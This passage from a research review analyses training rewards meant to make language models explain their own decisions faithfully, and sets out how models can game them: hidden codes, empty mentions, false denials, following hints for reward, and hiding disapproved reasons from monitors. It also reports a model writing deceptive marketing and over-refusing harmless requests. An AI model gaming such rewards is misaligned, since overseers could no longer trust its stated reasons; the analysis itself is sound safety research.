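| Mention strong suspicions only | 0.30 | 0.912 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

On balanced data, the informative model earns 0.725 and silence earns 0.50. In general, mentioning earns more than silence when sh is greater than (1 − s)f. With these hit and false-mention rates, that requires more than 20% of the insertions to be influential. The average reward on balanced data is (1 + h − f)/2, so any policy that ignores influence earns exactly 0.5. The same formula gives the F-AUROC of a model that writes explanations of only one length, so the theorem about F-AUROC also applies to the balanced reward.

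However, balancing also rewards the model for mentioning weak suspicions, which were right only about 20% of the time in the original 1,000 cases. A reader of those explanations would see 195 mentions, of which 60 were correct. The problem is worse when factors influence answers less often. Siegel and colleagues found that only 1.4% of their random insertions changed the answers of Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE, a test of common sense. If influence were that rare and the hit and false-mention rates stayed the same, only about one mention in twenty would be correct.

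Under phi, too, the best amount to mention depends on how common influence is. In the table, mentioning only strong suspicions gives the higher phi when influence is rare, but mentioning all suspicions gives the higher phi on balanced data, even though the model knows the same amount in every case. Siegel and colleagues saw this effect in practice when Qwen 2.5 72B appeared more faithful on both CCT and phi-CCT after they asked it for concise explanations. A developer could raise either score just by changing the length instruction.

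A better design might have the model state the chance that the insertion changed its answer, then score that number with the Brier rule. The model in the example would score best by reporting about 62%, 20% and 5% for its three levels of suspicion. The reader could then decide which suspicions to act on.

### Training with the agreement reward

Cheah and colleagues tested the balanced reward on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They trained the models on questions from e-SNLI and Social-IQA, which is about social situations. They tested them on held-out questions from the same datasets and on two datasets not used in training, ComVE and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

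They used two kinds of insertion. One was a random word, usually an adverb or adjective, which a language model picked from several candidates as the most natural-sounding. The other was a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is C", which always suggested a wrong answer. They kept sampling insertions until they had enough influential ones, then discarded the surplus of the more common kind to balance the data. They did this separately for each model, because an insertion that changes one model's answer may not change another's.

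The model first answered each question with and without the insertion. In a fresh context, it then received the altered question with its answer and wrote an explanation. GRPO compared 16 explanations per prompt and computed updates only from the explanation tokens, so the reward did not directly reinforce any answer, though the same weights produce both answers and explanations. Each run used up to 6,000 examples and took about 60 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

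The table shows the phi-CCT before and after training. The margins of error are between about 0.03 and 0.07.

| Model and training | Random words, held-out | Random words, new datasets | Hints, held-out | Hints, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.048 | −0.073 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Llama, trained on random words | 0.536 | 0.070 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Llama, trained on hints | 0.178 | 0.108 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
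| Qwen, untrained | 0.210 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| Qwen, trained on random words | 0.404 | 0.093 | 0.069 | 0.138 |
| Qwen, trained on hints | 0.208 | 0.115 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

The gains on familiar datasets are large. On balanced data, a phi of 0.664 means agreement in about 83% of cases if the two kinds of error are equally common. But the headline figure of 0.691 on new datasets applies only to Qwen with hints. Llama reached 0.246, and neither model did much better than chance with random words on new datasets.

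Training on one kind of insertion also did little to improve scores on the other. Cheah and colleagues write that Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on random words, and suggest that it had partly learned a general rule connecting influence to disclosure. But in their table, 0.178 is the score on random words after training on hints. The score on hints after training on random words is 0.057, barely above the untrained model's 0.038. Qwen showed no clear transfer in either direction on held-out questions.

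A second discrepancy is in a separate experiment that used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The text reports the same scores on hints for this experiment as for reinforcement learning (0.664, 0.607 and 0.691), but these match only the reinforcement learning table. In the fine-tuning table, Qwen scores 0.592 on held-out questions and 0.132 on new datasets. Llama's entries in that table may be mislabelled, since each trained version scores much higher on the kind of insertion it was not trained on. If Qwen's entries are right, its ability to detect the influence of hints generalised far less after fine-tuning than its disclosure did after reinforcement learning. When the fine-tuned models did detect an influence, they rarely mentioned it in their explanations.

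Cheah and colleagues looked for two ways of gaming the reward. First, a model might write less to reduce the risk of mentioning something irrelevant. Explanations did get shorter, especially when the model mentioned no insertion. Writing less can't raise the reward on balanced data unless the model also distinguishes between cases, but it leaves the reader with less context. Second, a model might copy long stretches of the prompt whenever it suspected an influence. The share of explanation words that also appeared in the prompt did not rise noticeably when the model correctly mentioned an influence, so such copying does not explain the gains.

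The influence labels are a more serious problem. Cheah and colleagues computed them once, from the original model before training, and warn that the gains may partly reflect the trained model's decisions drifting toward those labels. They did not measure the drift or any change in accuracy. The paper is also inconsistent about the final evaluation. One passage describes scoring explanations against the trained model's current decisions, and another describes scoring them against the original model's decisions. If the original model's decisions were used, drift could not have inflated the scores, but the scores would show less about whether the trained model explains its own current behaviour.

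### What counts as a mention

The published examples raise a further doubt about what the models learned. In one, a colleague's hint changed Qwen's answer to C. After training on hints, Qwen gave the usual justification from the text and then added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." The explanation earned full reward because it contains the word "colleague". But the added sentence presents the colleague as someone who happens to be right, so a reader wouldn't learn that the hint changed the answer. Llama ended one explanation similarly. Checking for copied text would not catch this, because one short sentence is enough to earn the reward.

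The models may also have learned when to add such a sentence without much self-knowledge. The hints always suggest a wrong answer, and the model sees both the hint and its own answer when it writes the explanation. If the two match, the hint probably changed the answer. A model could therefore score well by mentioning the hint whenever they match, a rule that anyone with the prompt and the answer could apply. The gameability theorems don't rule this out, because such mentions do depend on whether the hint influenced the answer.

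The examples don't fully fit this rule. In one, the family's hint matched an answer that the model would have given anyway, and both models trained on hints correctly left it out. Comparing the trained models with the simple matching rule would show how much of the score requires self-knowledge. This shortcut doesn't work with random words, which may be one reason the models did worse with them on new datasets.

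Word matching can also miss a reason that is phrased differently. One question asked whether a scene with two workers and some bystanders implied that there were "several educated people". The untrained Qwen used the word "educated" in its explanation and received the reward. After training on random words, it gave the same reason but wrote "education level", and received no reward. Siegel and colleagues note that an explanation can also count as mentioning a word even when it calls the word irrelevant.

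The influence label can also miss factors that the model used. If the input already contains a sufficient reason for the answer, adding a second one won't change the answer, even if the model uses both. The agreement reward then penalises the model for mentioning the second reason.

Admitting that a random adverb mattered is also unlikely to draw disapproval. Siegel and colleagues warn that if training rewards both faithfulness and human approval, a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would disapprove of its real reasons. Such a model could still score well on a test that inserts only harmless words.

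### Requiring the explanation to give the insertion as a reason

One remedy for empty mentions is to have a language model judge whether the text presents the insertion as a reason for the decision. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, did this with hints, added evidence, and instructions that put the model under pressure to deceive or to underperform. Each insertion had a target, such as the suggested answer or the deceptive reply. One judgement covered whether the final answer met the target, and the other whether the reasoning cited the insertion as a reason for choosing it. The reward was

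- +4 if both were true;
- −2 if only one was true;
- 0 if neither was true.

An aside like Qwen's about the colleague should no longer be enough. But this reward doesn't depend on what the model would have done without the insertion. Once the answer meets the target, citing the insertion adds 4 to the reward and not citing it subtracts 2, whether or not the insertion made any difference. A model that would have chosen B anyway therefore gets the highest reward by crediting the professor.

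The reward also favors models that are influenced by the insertions. A model that follows every insertion and says so scores 4 each time, while one that ignores them all scores 0. Because Fu and colleagues applied the reward to the answer as well as the reasoning, training can push the model toward following hints, or toward deceiving people when the prompt encourages it.

They trained three open models and had three other models monitor the reasoning. A score combining detection of an insertion's role with avoidance of false alarms rose in all nine pairings of trained model and monitor. The largest gain was for Mistral Small 3.2, from 46 to 76 out of 100. In one test case, the model had to market a VPN app that secretly collected user data, under pressure to increase downloads. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its reasoning that it must refuse to deceive users, then promoted the app's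 privacy anyway. After training, it attributed this choice in its reasoning to the instruction to consider downloads, and the monitors recognised the influence in all 12 of their judgements, up from 1 of 12. The answer was as deceptive as before, but the reasoning now included a plausible explanation for it.

Fu and colleagues say that these gains do not establish better faithfulness. One reason is that an answer can meet the target even if the insertion did not cause it. Suppose a model chooses B 50% of the time with a hint and 20% without. If its answers with and without the hint come from separate random runs, nobody can tell which B answers the hint caused, only that it caused at least 60% of them. Fu and colleagues derived limits on how often a monitor detects the hint's role in the answers the hint caused. If the monitor reports an influence in 70% of all B answers, its detection rate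 for those the hint caused could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

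## Can rewards for helping an observer predict the model be gamed?

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help a reader predict what the model will do next. Researchers score explanations by having a simulator, either a person or another model, read the explanation and predict the model's answer to a counterfactual, a changed version of the question. The explanation scores well if the prediction is right. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation was misleading.

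This kind of reward doesn't rely on matching words, and it can test any change to the input, not only an inserted hint.

### What the reward pays for

Let x be the original question, y the model's answer, e its explanation, x′ the counterfactual and y′ the model's answer to it. The simulator receives c = (x, y, x′), with or without e, and assigns a probability q(y′) to each possible y′. Suppose we score its prediction with the logarithmic rule, using log₂ q(y′) as the reward.

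This rule is strictly proper, so the simulator does best by stating the true probabilities. An ideal simulator knows exactly how the model's explanations and answers go together, and can therefore do so. Its expected reward is minus the entropy H, which measures the uncertainty that remains about y′ in bits. The expected gain from reading the explanation is therefore

H(Y′ | C) − H(Y′ | C, E) = I(Y′; E | C).

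The right-hand side is the mutual information, the amount of information the explanation adds about the counterfactual answer beyond what the simulator already had. It depends only on which explanations go with which answers. If we replace every explanation with a different text, keeping distinct explanations distinct, the ideal simulator's forecasts and the reward stay the same.

For example, Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a set of hints that changed 35% of the answers that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gave to MMLU questions. Suppose a simulator knows only this rate and must say whether a particular answer would change if the hint were removed. Its uncertainty is

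−0.35 log₂ 0.35 − 0.65 log₂ 0.65 ≈ 0.93 bits.

An explanation that always reveals whether the hint mattered earns all 0.93 bits. The model can do this in plain English, by writing "I followed the professor" when it did. It can also start its explanation with "Well" when the hint mattered and "So" when it didn't, and otherwise write only about the subject matter. Or it can deny being influenced exactly when it was influenced. An ideal simulator would learn to read any of these codes, so they all earn the same reward.

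The rule is proper for the simulator's forecast, but it doesn't check whether the sentences are true. It still gives the model a reason to reveal what it knows about its own behaviour, since withholding information lowers the reward.

The baseline also removes a shortcut the agreement reward allowed, mentioning the hint whenever it matches the answer. The simulator is already given the answer, and a hint can't have caused an answer that contradicts it. If half the answers match the hint and the hint caused 70% of those matches, the remaining uncertainty about whether the hint caused the answer averages 0.44 bits per question. Mentioning the hint at every match gives an ideal simulator no new information, so it earns no reward.

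### Freezing the simulator

If the simulator trains together with the model, the two can drift into a private code, since both do better when the simulator predicts correctly. The obvious remedy is to freeze the simulator, which means keeping its weights fixed during training. Let p be the true distribution of the counterfactual answer, and q_e the frozen simulator's forecast after reading e. The expected score is then

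−H(p) − D(p ‖ q_e),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the forecast equals p and positive otherwise. The best explanation is whichever text brings this particular simulator's forecast closest to p.

Freezing the simulator rules out most private codes. A frozen simulator has learned ordinary English, so it won't interpret "Well" as a sign that the hint mattered. A false denial now scores badly. If it makes the simulator 95% sure of the wrong answer, the score is log₂ 0.05, or about −4.3 bits.

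However, freezing doesn't guarantee that every sentence in the explanation is true. Suppose the model writes, "Without the professor's line I would have chosen C, because C is the most specific option." If the counterfactual only removes the professor's line, the reward depends only on the first half of this sentence. The model could give any reason for preferring C, or none, and get the same reward.

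The model also has an incentive to adjust its wording to how the simulator interprets words. Suppose the chance that the hint mattered is 0.8, but the simulator interprets "probably" as 0.6 and "almost certainly" as 0.8. Writing "almost certainly" then earns 0.13 bits more than writing "probably", even though "probably" is more accurate. Training can also exploit stranger quirks, such as phrases that affect one simulator's forecast but mean nothing to a person. Testing the explanations on simulators not used in training would expose some of these problems.

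Most experiments reward a correct guess instead of using the logarithmic rule. Like the agreement reward, this ignores degrees of certainty. An explanation that correctly raises the observer's estimate of the chance of influence from 10% to 40% earns nothing, since "no influence" is still the best guess.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

In early versions of this test, the simulator had to predict the model's answer to the same question that the explanation was about. An explanation could then succeed by restating the answer, a problem known as label leakage. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to control for it. They counted an explanation as leaking if a simulator could predict the answer from the explanation alone. By this measure, about 85% of human explanations leak in CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% in e-SNLI.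 They wanted to measure what the explanation added, though they did not regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a reason often implies its conclusion.

Their score, LAS, first finds how much the explanation improves the simulator's accuracy over the question alone. It does this separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then takes the plain average:

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁),

where LAS₀ is the improvement for non-leaking explanations and LAS₁ the improvement for leaking ones.

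Weighting the two groups equally gives the smaller one too much influence when their sizes differ greatly. If 970 of 1,000 explanations leak, the other 30 determine half the score, so each counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) raises a related objection, that the adjustment may not be enough when leakage is very frequent.

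LAS would also be easy to exploit as a reward. Suppose a model restates its answer only when the simulator would have been wrong from the question alone, and writes filler otherwise. Every restatement corrects a wrong prediction, so LAS₁ can reach 1. The filler doesn't change the simulator's predictions, so LAS₀ is 0. LAS is the average of the two, so the model can score as much as 0.5 without giving any reasons.

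Hase and colleagues trained explanations with a simulator, using a substitute for LAS that gradient descent could optimise. They described the training as a game in which the agents share the goal of a correct prediction and are penalised for merely restating the answer. This improved LAS in some settings.

Chen and colleagues tested explanations on questions other than the one being explained, so that an explanation couldn't pass just by restating the original answer. In one case, GPT-4 said that it is hard to find a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but misleading about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

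They measured precision, the share of counterfactuals on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer, counting only those for which the explanation implies an answer. With human readers, precision on yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. As a check, they made the model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

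Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.012, compared with 0.388 between different people's plausibility ratings). So rewarding explanations that people like would probably not make them more predictive. Chen and colleagues suggested using reinforcement learning on the simulator's score instead.

Precision on its own would be a poor reward, though. A model could raise it by making only narrow, safe claims, because questions outside those claims don't count. Chen and colleagues proposed a second measure, generality, which rises with the variety of counterfactuals an explanation covers. Generality discourages narrow claims, but neither measure accounts for whether the reader could have made the same predictions without the explanation. A model could score well by stating general truths the reader already knows.

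### How much of the gain needs self-knowledge

*ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanation methods, points out that an explanation can help a simulator predict a model even if whoever wrote it knows nothing about the model's internals. If the model usually answers correctly, explaining the subject to the simulator will help it predict the model's answers. The benchmark therefore uses questions without an objective answer and tests the simulator on a different distribution of questions from the one it learned from.

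Mayne and colleagues subtract what the simulator could do without the explanation. Let A₀ be its accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. Their normalised simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

An increase in accuracy from 70% to 80% gives an NSG of one third, because the explanation removed a third of the errors. The 11% to 37% given earlier are NSG values, and the corresponding increases in accuracy were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

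The counterfactuals came from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and each differed from the original case in at most two features. This avoids the odd sentences that random word insertions can produce, and it lets features interact. Averaged across models, NSG was 42.8% for diabetes prediction but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it avoids taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the genders.

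Even a perfect explanation could not bring NSG to 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit for two models by sampling each one repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, the estimated limit was 77.8% but the measured NSG was only 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

They suggest that NSG could serve as a training incentive, but little of the current gain depends on self-knowledge. When they replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the substitutes achieved between 88% and 95% of the original NSG across the five model families. The outside explanations may still be right, since models trained on similar text may decide for similar reasons. But a model trained on NSG could probably improve more easily by writing a better general account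 of the subject than by looking for its own reasons. Using an outside explanation as the baseline would reward the part that only the model can supply, but that part is only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, so the reward would be noisy.

An explainer can do very well on these measures after being trained without access to the internals of the models it explains. *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (Malladi and Srivastava, ICML 2026) presented OPeX, an eight-billion-parameter model that explains other models' behaviour and was trained with GRPO on two rewards. Recoverability measures whether someone can use the explanation to reconstruct the model's predictions on examples the explainer saw, and simulatability measures the same for new examples. *MaNtLE* (2023) evaluated an earlier explainer on a similar pair of measures and called the first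 one "faithfulness".

OPeX scored about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability, higher than GPT-4o, MaNtLE and explanations written by people. In a user study, its explanations improved people's classification accuracy by 15% over strong baselines. GRPO can therefore make explanations much more useful for prediction.

They don't show that the explanations describe how the models decide. In principle, an explanation could achieve perfect recoverability by listing the examples and their labels. Simulatability prevents this, but it can't distinguish between two rules that agree on the test data. Suppose a loan classifier relies on postcodes, and an explanation says it relies on income. If poor applicants mostly live in the same few postcodes, the false explanation will predict the classifier's decisions almost as well as the true one. Only unusual cases, such as a rich applicant in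 a poor postcode, would reveal that it is false.

### Simulators that barely use the explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found that the simulator's forecast often barely responds to the explanation, although we have assumed so far that it does. They repeated and extended ConSim, a 2025 test by some of the same researchers. In ConSim, a language model acts as the simulator: it learns about a text classifier and then predicts its labels for new texts. The simulator may see examples of the classifier's decisions, with explanations given as influential words, concepts extracted from the classifier's internals, or written rationales.

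Explanations changed the predictions only slightly. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, concepts and influential words gave statistically significant gains, but these were small compared with the variation between settings. Results were similar with two other simulators, but the pattern reversed with Llama-3.1-8B.

The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. In one task, the classifier labeled each biography as a dentist's, physician's or surgeon's. One method linked the dentist class to terms such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another listed terms that counted against that class, such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both methods led to the same average accuracy, 0.712.

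Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly did the classification task themselves. On several datasets, a simulator that saw only the task description and the class names predicted more than 70% of the classifier's labels. The test contained equal numbers of the classifier's correct and incorrect decisions, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%. To score 70%, it must also reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

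ConSim tries to block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as Class_0. Poché and colleagues then tested a baseline "explanation" that simply names the real class, for instance by associating Class_0 with "surgeon". It beat every real explanation method, even though it contains no information about how the classifier decides. With three classes, there are six ways to match names to labels, so the baseline can supply up to log₂ 6 (about 2.6) bits of information about the labels. Hiding the class names in the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because synonyms and descriptions can reveal the same mapping.

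Poché and colleagues say that their results don't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Most of the explanations were of small classifiers, not language models' explanations of themselves. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the simulators couldn't do the task well on their own.

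If the simulator makes the same prediction for every explanation in a GRPO group during training, the model learns nothing from that group about which explanation is better. If the reward depends only on the simulator's accuracy and training also updates the model's answers, the model can still raise the reward by giving the answers the simulator would predict. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more cases where the model errs, using several simulators, choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and always including a baseline that leaks the labels.

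### Training on the simulator's predictions

Hase and Potts ran the most detailed test of such a reward on language models' own reasoning, using a method they introduced called Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST). They trained gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 models, mostly with a DeepSeek model as the frozen simulator. The explanation was the chain of thought, so it came before the answer.

They used two kinds of counterfactual. In the first, the original question contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and the simulator predicted what the model would answer without it. They trained on six kinds of hint and kept six others for testing. In the second, a language model wrote a related question, for example by asking about a different entity or replacing "most" with "least". They looked for questions on which the simulator's own answer differed from the model's, so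 that the simulator would need the model's reasoning to predict correctly.

The simulator made one prediction with the reasoning and another from the model's answer alone. The reward depended on both:

| Prediction with the reasoning | Prediction from the answer alone | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +5 |
| Right | Right | +1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | −5 |

When the reasoning failed the test, an untrained copy of the model rewrote it up to ten times, stopping once the simulator predicted correctly. For hints, its instructions were to say explicitly that the hint had influenced the answer. Training then made the successful texts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Hase and Potts repeated the process for up to six rounds with new outputs from the model.

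On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the simulator initially detected 12% of the cases where a hint had changed the answer. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. If hints changed 35% of the answers, as on MMLU, predictions with these error rates would carry about 0.59 of the available 0.93 bits, up from about 0.02 before training.

The next table shows how far the gains extended. The score, in per cent, is the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of uninfluenced cases without a false alarm.

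| Trained model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, trained on MMLU | MMLU | 51 | 79 |
| gpt-oss-20b, trained on MMLU | ARC (science) | 55 | 90 |
| gpt-oss-20b, trained on MMLU | ETHICS (everyday morality) | 36 | 64 |
| gpt-oss-20b, trained on MMLU | MedQA (medicine) | 25 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B, trained on hints for an answer | Hints for an answer | 34 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B, trained on hints against an answer | Hints against an answer | 53 | 57 |

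These gains came from the reasoning, because predictions from the answer alone stayed about as accurate as before. Task accuracy usually fell by only one or two percentage points. The untrained models already had some of the relevant knowledge, since describing the test in Qwen3-235B's prompt raised its score by 11 points, compared with 36 points from training.

In one example, a user asked whether it had been wrong to eat their husband's doughnut and said they thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted this opinion in its reasoning but justified "no" on the ground that taking the doughnut was minor. After training, its reasoning contained an argument for "yes" followed by the sentence "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." This is much clearer than the empty mentions that the agreement reward produced, but it also includes the counterfactual answer,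 so the simulator only has to copy it. Here the leaked answer is part of an honest account, but the reward would have been the same if the model had invented the argument for "yes".

The model is unlikely to have simply confessed whenever its answer matched the hint. A fifth of the hints pointed to the correct answer, which a capable model would usually have given anyway, so this rule would have raised many more false alarms than Hase and Potts observed. But the model could have solved the question on its merits and confessed when its own solution disagreed with the hint. This would predict its behaviour well without direct access to what had swayed it.

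Training clearly failed for hints against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. These hints changed 18% of Qwen3-235B's answers, nearly as many as the 22% changed by hints in favour of an answer. The model learned the training examples perfectly but hardly improved on new ones. Hase and Potts connect this failure to language models' known difficulties with negation. The result also suggests that training taught the model to report certain kinds of influence, rather than to report in general what had influenced it.

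Related questions raised simulator accuracy by about two percentage points, much less than hints did. Training on one kind of counterfactual did not transfer to the other, so Hase and Potts trained a separate model for each. Another of their experiments suggests why related questions are harder. They placed the hint only in the counterfactual, so the model had to explain in advance how a hint would affect it and ended up guessing which hint to discuss. Because a model can explain only what it predicts the simulator will need, the choice of counterfactuals determines which influences it learns to disclose.

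The training method also affected the wording. Hase and Potts compared rewriting with pure reinforcement learning, which sampled eight outputs per question and rewrote none of them. Reinforcement learning lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words on average, while rewriting left it at 133. Reinforcement learning also took more than ten hours to reach a score of 78, which rewriting reached in two, and it did worse on new kinds of hint (about 67, compared with 81). Longer reasoning probably helped the simulator more often at the start, and training then reinforced length. Pure reinforcement learning gave very weak results with most simulators, so this comparison used the one that suited it best.

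On two of the four datasets with related questions (everyday morality and law), the simulator became more accurate mainly because the model's answers became easier to predict, even without the reasoning. The reward encourages this because a correct prediction earns 1 even when the reasoning adds nothing. On the other two datasets, the reasoning became more useful. Its advantage over the answer alone rose from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 on questions about justice.

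With hints, the reward can instead encourage the model to follow them. The simulator rarely guesses from the answer alone that a hint mattered, so the model can usually earn the reward of 5 only by following a hint and admitting it. A model that resists the hint usually earns only 1. Hase and Potts warn that a value above 5 can make models follow hints more often. They chose 5 because it kept how often large models followed hints roughly constant. They also trained on the model's answers to the questions without hints, to keep those answers stable. A smaller value sometimes made the simulator more accurate while reducing the influence of hints.

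A model can increase a reward that depends on the simulator's accuracy by becoming more predictable, or one that depends only on improvement over the baseline by behaving in ways that nobody would guess without the explanation. No choice of reward weights removes both incentives while the model's answers can change.

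## What if the model changes its behaviour to fit its explanation?

Proper scoring rules depend on three conditions, one of which is that the report must not affect the outcome. A weather forecast meets this condition because it can't cause rain. The condition is especially hard for self-explanation to meet, because the training that changes a model's explanations can also change the behaviour they describe.

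### Forecasts that move the outcome

A prediction is performative if making it can change the outcome. The term comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of automated credit scoring, where customers change their finances to suit the model until it no longer works. A prediction can also make itself more likely to come true, as when a forecast of a bank run leads people to withdraw their money.

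*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that proper scoring rules do not guarantee accurate reports when a prediction can affect its own outcome. Let q be the reported probability of an event, and f(q) its actual probability after the forecaster reports q. A report is accurate if q = f(q), which makes it a fixed point of f.

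Suppose f(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q. The only accurate report is 0.4. The expected Brier penalty is

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)) = 0.20 + 0.1q.

The accurate report therefore receives a penalty of 0.24, while a report of 0 receives only 0.20. The report of 0 is false, because the event still has a 20% chance of happening. This inaccuracy adds 0.04 to the penalty, but the more predictable outcome reduces it by 0.08.

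The same problem arises with other numbers. The slope of the expected penalty is 2(q − f(q)) + f′(q)(1 − 2q). At an accurate report the first term is zero, so the slope is zero only if the report has no influence there or q is one half. Otherwise, a slightly false report has a lower expected penalty. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper rule fails for some f, even when there is only one accurate report. They also proved that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, an accurate report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never the best one.

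The size of the error depends on how much influence the report has. Under the Brier rule, the error is at most the steepest slope of f times the distance between the report and one half. For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows an upper limit on the influence can make the error as small as desired by using a different rule. However, that rule penalizes mistakes at some probabilities exponentially more than at others, so a trained model might learn to be accurate only where the penalties are large. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

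Suppose a model states how often it follows a professor's hint, and its behaviour moves partway towards the statement, as in the example. Claiming "never" scores better than claiming the accurate 40%, although the model still follows the hint 20% of the time. If the behaviour moves all the way, so that f(q) = q, every statement is accurate. The expected penalty is then q(1 − q), which is zero for both "always" and "never". Training therefore favours behaving the same way in every case over behaviour that depends on the case, but it doesn't favour the better of "always" and "never".

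### One score, two gradients

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, built a training method that can move either the explanation or the behaviour. They ask the model a general question x′, such as how it handles requests involving discrimination, and sample an explanation e. Separately, they give it a concrete request x of that kind and sample a response y. Neither output is visible to the model when it writes the other. A consistency score φ(e, y) then measures how well the explanation fits the response. The gradient of the expected score is

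E[φ(e, y) · (∇ log π(y | x) + ∇ log π(e | x′))],

where π is the model's probability of producing the text. The first term changes the behaviour and the second changes the explanation. Pres and colleagues could use either term alone (behaviour training or explanation training) or mix the two.

They first tested explanation training on imaginary coins, where they could calculate consistency exactly. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to produce sequences of flips for 100 named coins, whose chances of heads ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. For 50 coins, the model also learned to write a short program stating the chance of heads. For the other 50, it saw only flips. They then applied explanation training to 40 of those 50, using the logarithmic scoring rule to reward each stated chance by the log-likelihood it gave to the model's own flips.

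Accuracy is given as R², which is 1 for perfect reports and 0 for reports no better than stating the average for every coin. Measured against the model's own flips, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 training coins and from 0.24 to 0.64 on the 10 coins held out of explanation training. A comparison model trained directly on the true chances for the other 90 coins reached 0.62 on those 10. Explanation training therefore taught the model something general about reporting its own behaviour, and worked about as well as training on the true chances.

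In this test, a model free to change its flips could improve its score by making every coin deterministic. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest reporter receives a penalty of 0.69 per flip for a fair coin but none for a coin that always lands heads. Pres and colleagues guarded against drift in the flips by also training the model to keep giving high probability to sequences it had produced beforehand.

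The second test used 756 requests that probe a model's safety behaviour. The explanation was a rule of two or three sentences about what the model would refuse, what it would provide, and when. Eight judges, each a copy of the untrained Llama prompted with a different moral outlook, scored whether the response followed the rule. Pres and colleagues hoped that a vague rule would divide the judges.

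In the table, HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and a failure means that the model complied with one. NSG is the share of an auditor's prediction errors that the explanation removes, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor. For the last column, Gemini read the rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse under it. The column shows the share that the model refused.

| Training | HarmBench failures | NSG | Predicted refusals that were right |
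|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | −0.09 | 36% |
| Explanation only | below 15% | 0.81 | 92% |
| Both | 3.5% | 0.66 | 91% |
| Behaviour only | 0.5% | −0.29 | 62% |

The two headline improvements, from 36% to 92% and from 15.0% to 0.5%, come from different models. The mixed model predicted refusals nearly as well as the best model and also became much safer, though not as safe as the model given only behaviour training.

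Behaviour training made the model more predictable but its explanations less useful. Without seeing any rule, Gemini predicted 78.5% of the behaviour-trained model's decisions, up from 73.0% for the original model. An NSG of −0.29 implies that reading the rule reduced this to about 72%. Pres and colleagues suggest that the original rules were vague, so training the model to follow them made it generally cautious, which an auditor can predict without reading the rule. The trained model also refused 10% of harmless requests, although the paper describes over-refusal as a small problem. The paper gives the original model's refusal rate as 1% in one place and 3% in another.

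Explanation training had a different weakness. In one example, the model wrote a company policy that gave an AI assistant final control over product priorities. Its original rule for requests about human control over AI was a poor guide to this response. After explanation training, the model still wrote the policy, but its rule now covered instructions for hacking credit card systems, descriptions of suicide methods and instructions for physical harm. The jury gave the new rule and the response a perfect score, even though it had been told to reject any rule on a different topic from the request.

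The new rule is probably true, and it helps an auditor infer that the model will comply with everything less extreme. This may account for much of the high NSG. But a reader learns little from the rule about how the model treats questions of AI authority. The rule may also make the refusal test easier, because Gemini writes the test requests near the boundary of the stated rule, and most safety-trained models would refuse requests based on a rule about extreme harms.

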